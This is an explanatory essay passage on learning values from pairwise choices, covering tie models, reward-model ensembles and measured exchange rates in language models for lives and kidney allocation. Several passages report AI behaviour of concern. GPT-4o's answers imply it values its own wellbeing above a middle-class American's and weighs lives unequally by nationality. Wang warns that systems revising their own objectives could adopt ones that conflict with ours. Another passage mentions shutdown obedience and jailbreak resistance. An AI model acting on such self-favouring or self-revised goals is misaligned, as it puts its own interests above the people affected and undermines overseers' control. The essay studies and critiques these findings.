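The pooled reward ranks ten lives above 90 hectares but below 100, which implies a rate between 9 and 10 hectares per life. None of the planners has a rate in that range, and two of the three would rather save the lives than keep the 100 hectares. If the planners had been asked only about those two programmes, the learner would have ranked the lives first. Including the two smaller wetland programmes reversed that ranking, although neither was any planner's first choice.

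Siththaranjan and his co-authors proposed learning a spread of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. In their experiments with chatbots, this revealed that the training data mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. Using the spread to choose answers cautiously also made the chatbot less vulnerable to prompts designed to get round its safety training. A wide spread is a sign that one score may be misleading, but developers can't tell from the spread alone whether different people disagree or one person is undecided.

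### Learning from "I can't decide"

Another remedy is to let people report ties. Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties in the 1960s. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) notes that Liu and co-authors applied such extensions to language models in 2024 and found that ignoring ties made learning less accurate.

The usual tie models predict a tie when two scores are close, which works badly for the planner whose values permit any rate from 5 to 20 hectares per life. To make ten lives tie with every area from 50 to 200 hectares, a model could give a life 12.5 points and a hectare one point, and treat any gap of up to 75 points as a tie. But it would also predict that she can't choose between 100 and 110 hectares of wetland, even though the larger area is plainly better.

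Flanigan and Si avoid this problem by keeping a person's priorities separate. In their model, each priority favours one option by some amount, weighted by its importance. Let r be the sum of these amounts regardless of which option they favour, and let κ be the amount by which one side outweighs the other. The person is indifferent if r is very small, because nothing important is at stake. She is in conflict if

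|κ| < τr,

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Otherwise she has a preference.

This formula reproduces the planner's range exactly if the weight on a life is ten times the weight on a hectare and τ is one-third. When she compares ten lives with W hectares, she is in conflict if |100 − W| is less than (100 + W)/3, which is true only when W is between 50 and 200. She is never in conflict over two areas of wetland, because every consideration favours the larger one.

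Flanigan and Si used simulations to measure the errors that forced choices cause. Their simulated people chose among candidates with five features. When a person was indifferent or in conflict but had to answer, she tossed a coin, followed her most important decisive priority, or picked the candidate most like herself. A learner that treated these answers as ordinary Bradley–Terry choices got the weights wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions lost at most 2.6% of the utility at stake on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst cases.

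The learner did much better when people could report that they were undecided. At a moderate level of indecision, after 100 questions, the error in the weights was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. The error was 0.16 when people were forced to choose and made exactly the kind of random errors the learner was designed for, and 0.34 when the learner discarded the undecided answers. An undecided answer can be more informative than a choice because it suggests that the two sides are nearly equal in value, while a choice shows only which side is worth more.

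In the simulations, it made almost no difference whether people could report indifference and conflict separately or had only a general "can't decide" option. That partly answers Wang's objection to an "incommensurable" button, since people wouldn't need to understand the term. But the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random error, while real people might press the button to save effort. The simulations also scored every decision against one set of true weights, even when the person was conflicted about it.

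Results on real data have been less encouraging. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained four language models on 3,960 answers from McElfresh's second survey, including the coin flips. Training raised the share of new answers that the most accurate model predicted correctly from 45% to 66%. The models also began to flip coins, which they had never done before training, but more than 60% of their flips came when the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the flips that people made. The prompts described the patients but not the person answering, so the models had no way to learn which people flipped coins or why.

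Some priorities would stay hidden even if a "can't decide" button worked perfectly. Someone may want kidneys to go to men and women in fair proportion. Her answer about one pair of patients would then depend on who gets the other kidneys. Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise comparisons can't reveal the strongest priorities of this kind, even to an algorithm designed to look for them. They suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to learn how much each one matters.

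### When several reward models disagree

A system can also give each option a list of scores, often called a vector, instead of a single total. Wang describes work by Bertsimas and co-authors on how far donated livers should travel within the United States. They simulated hundreds of allocation rules and recorded the deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances under each. They could then identify the rules that did worse than another rule on some measures and better on none, and they left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers.

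Scoring each value separately makes too many choices look hard. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in one respect, so a system that only compares lists of scores can't rule out the cake. To tell easy choices from hard ones, it needs some limit on how much of one good can make up for a loss of another.

Benavoli and colleagues use the strictest possible limit because they want a system to put obeying a shutdown instruction ahead of its other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks could justify disobeying. This seems sensible, since developers don't want the system to trade obedience to that instruction for anything else. The same rule would work badly for lives and money, which people do trade against each other when the risks are small.

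Wang's proposal for finding hard choices is less strict. A system would contain several reward models with slightly different weights, and would rank one option above another only if all the models did. If the models' exchange rates ran from 5 to 20 hectares per life, the system would label as hard the same choices that the planner with that range finds hard. Wang presents the proposal as conceptual and doesn't test it.

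The results would depend heavily on how the models were trained. If a developer trained ten models on the same forced choices from different random starting settings, their rates would differ mainly by chance. With enough data, they might all converge on a rate of about 12.5 for the coin-tossing planner, and her range would disappear. Training each model on a different person would preserve more disagreement, but if two people have firm rates of 5 and 20, it doesn't follow that either would accept the other's rate.

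When the models disagree, Wang considers three things the system could do. It could hand the decision to a person, if there is time. It could pick a model at random, which is fast, but it would have to keep using that model to avoid waste. Or it could deliberate and change its own objectives until it had a preference, as people sometimes do. Wang argues that no known technology can do this the way people do, and that it may be unwise to build, since a system that can revise its objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours.

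### Exchange rates in language models

The inference from choices to values also works in the other direction, with a language model as the subject. Mantas Mazeika and co-authors did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another, and required them to pick one. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y was as close as possible to

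Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To calculate exchange rates, they fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of N units of each good, then worked out how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another.

The results for GPT-4o attracted the most attention. Its answers implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. They also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American ones. In another comparison, they ranked the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

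A weak preference can produce a ratio of ten to one if the model's choices depend little on the number of lives. Suppose a model picks Japanese lives over the same number of American lives 60% of the time. If it also picks ten American lives over one only 60% of the time, the implied rate is ten to one. If it picks the ten lives 99% of the time, the implied rate is only about 1.3 to one. Both figures assume that the curves for the two countries have the same slope and that all the variances are equal. Similarly, people who offered only slightly more for a much better car safety device produced inflated prices.

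The order and wording of the questions matter too. Mazeika and his co-authors asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear to be indifferent. Averaging removes the bias towards one position, but it can't distinguish a model that ranks the outcomes equally from one that doesn't rank them at all. Their prompts also described states of the world without saying what would otherwise happen. A model told that people in some country had survived could infer something about how many had been in danger, and its answer would then reflect more than the value it placed on their lives.

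In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that language models' apparent cultural preferences often changed when the format of a question changed slightly. They also questioned the results about lives in different countries, because the differences largely depended on not allowing the model to give a neutral answer.

Offering a neutral answer doesn't always have this effect. Dickerson and colleagues let language models flip a coin between two kidney patients, and the models rarely did. Most also avoided four other neutral answers: that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the two were too similar, or that the model needed more information. Some models also seemed to have no finite exchange rate between the patients' characteristics. Two DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, regardless of that patient's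 drinking or health.

More recent tests found nearly the opposite. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models on cases in which two patients needed a kidney and one patient's drinking, smoking, drug use or diet may have contributed to their illness. The models held the patients with these habits about as responsible for their behaviour as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. Most people gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models overwhelmingly preferred to allocate it at random. If anything, the models favoured random allocation more when they could reason at length before answering. The results were similar when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation.

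The two studies used different models and different cases, so either difference could explain the contrast. The models in the later study also tended to say it was unfair to allocate a kidney based on past behaviour. Their random choices therefore look more like a firm preference for a lottery than a failure to rank the patients. An observer who forced them to pick a patient could still calculate a penalty for past drinking, even though they reject such a penalty when free to do so.

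### Whether the same objections apply

Forcing a language model to choose doesn't show that it has complete preferences, any more than it does with a person. But researchers can test language models more thoroughly. They can ask the same question thousands of times without the model remembering its earlier answers, reverse the order of the options, and add one life at a time to see when the choice changes. Fatigue and second thoughts between sessions can't explain the results.

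Consistent answers to one version of a question are weak evidence of a scale. Across the 14 choices that Dickerson and colleagues borrowed from earlier research, people went against the majority 17% of the time. Each language model departed from its own most common answer between 0.2% and 6% of the time. A stable ranking would explain this consistency, but so would a fixed habit, like that of the planner who always defaulted to lives.

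Another objection to the psychological reading is Wang's argument that a language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is playing the part of someone making a decision, since it has no holiday to plan. Mazeika and his co-authors found that they could predict the fitted utilities from activity inside the models, which is some evidence against the utilities existing only in the researchers' calculations. But, as with brain scans, activity that tracks a fitted utility needn't produce the choice.

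If a planner's values permit any rate from 5 to 20, a system that works for her has a moral reason to respect that range. Nobody has the same reason to respect a language model's ten-to-one rate between nationalities, and a developer can correct it as a fault without first deciding whether the model really holds it as a value.

The as-if reading is therefore often the most useful one for a developer, because it concerns what the system will do. But an exchange rate estimated from abstract questions may not predict how the system behaves in other settings. A hospital that wants a language model to help allocate kidneys should test it on the hospital's own cases and forms, with and without the option of a lottery.
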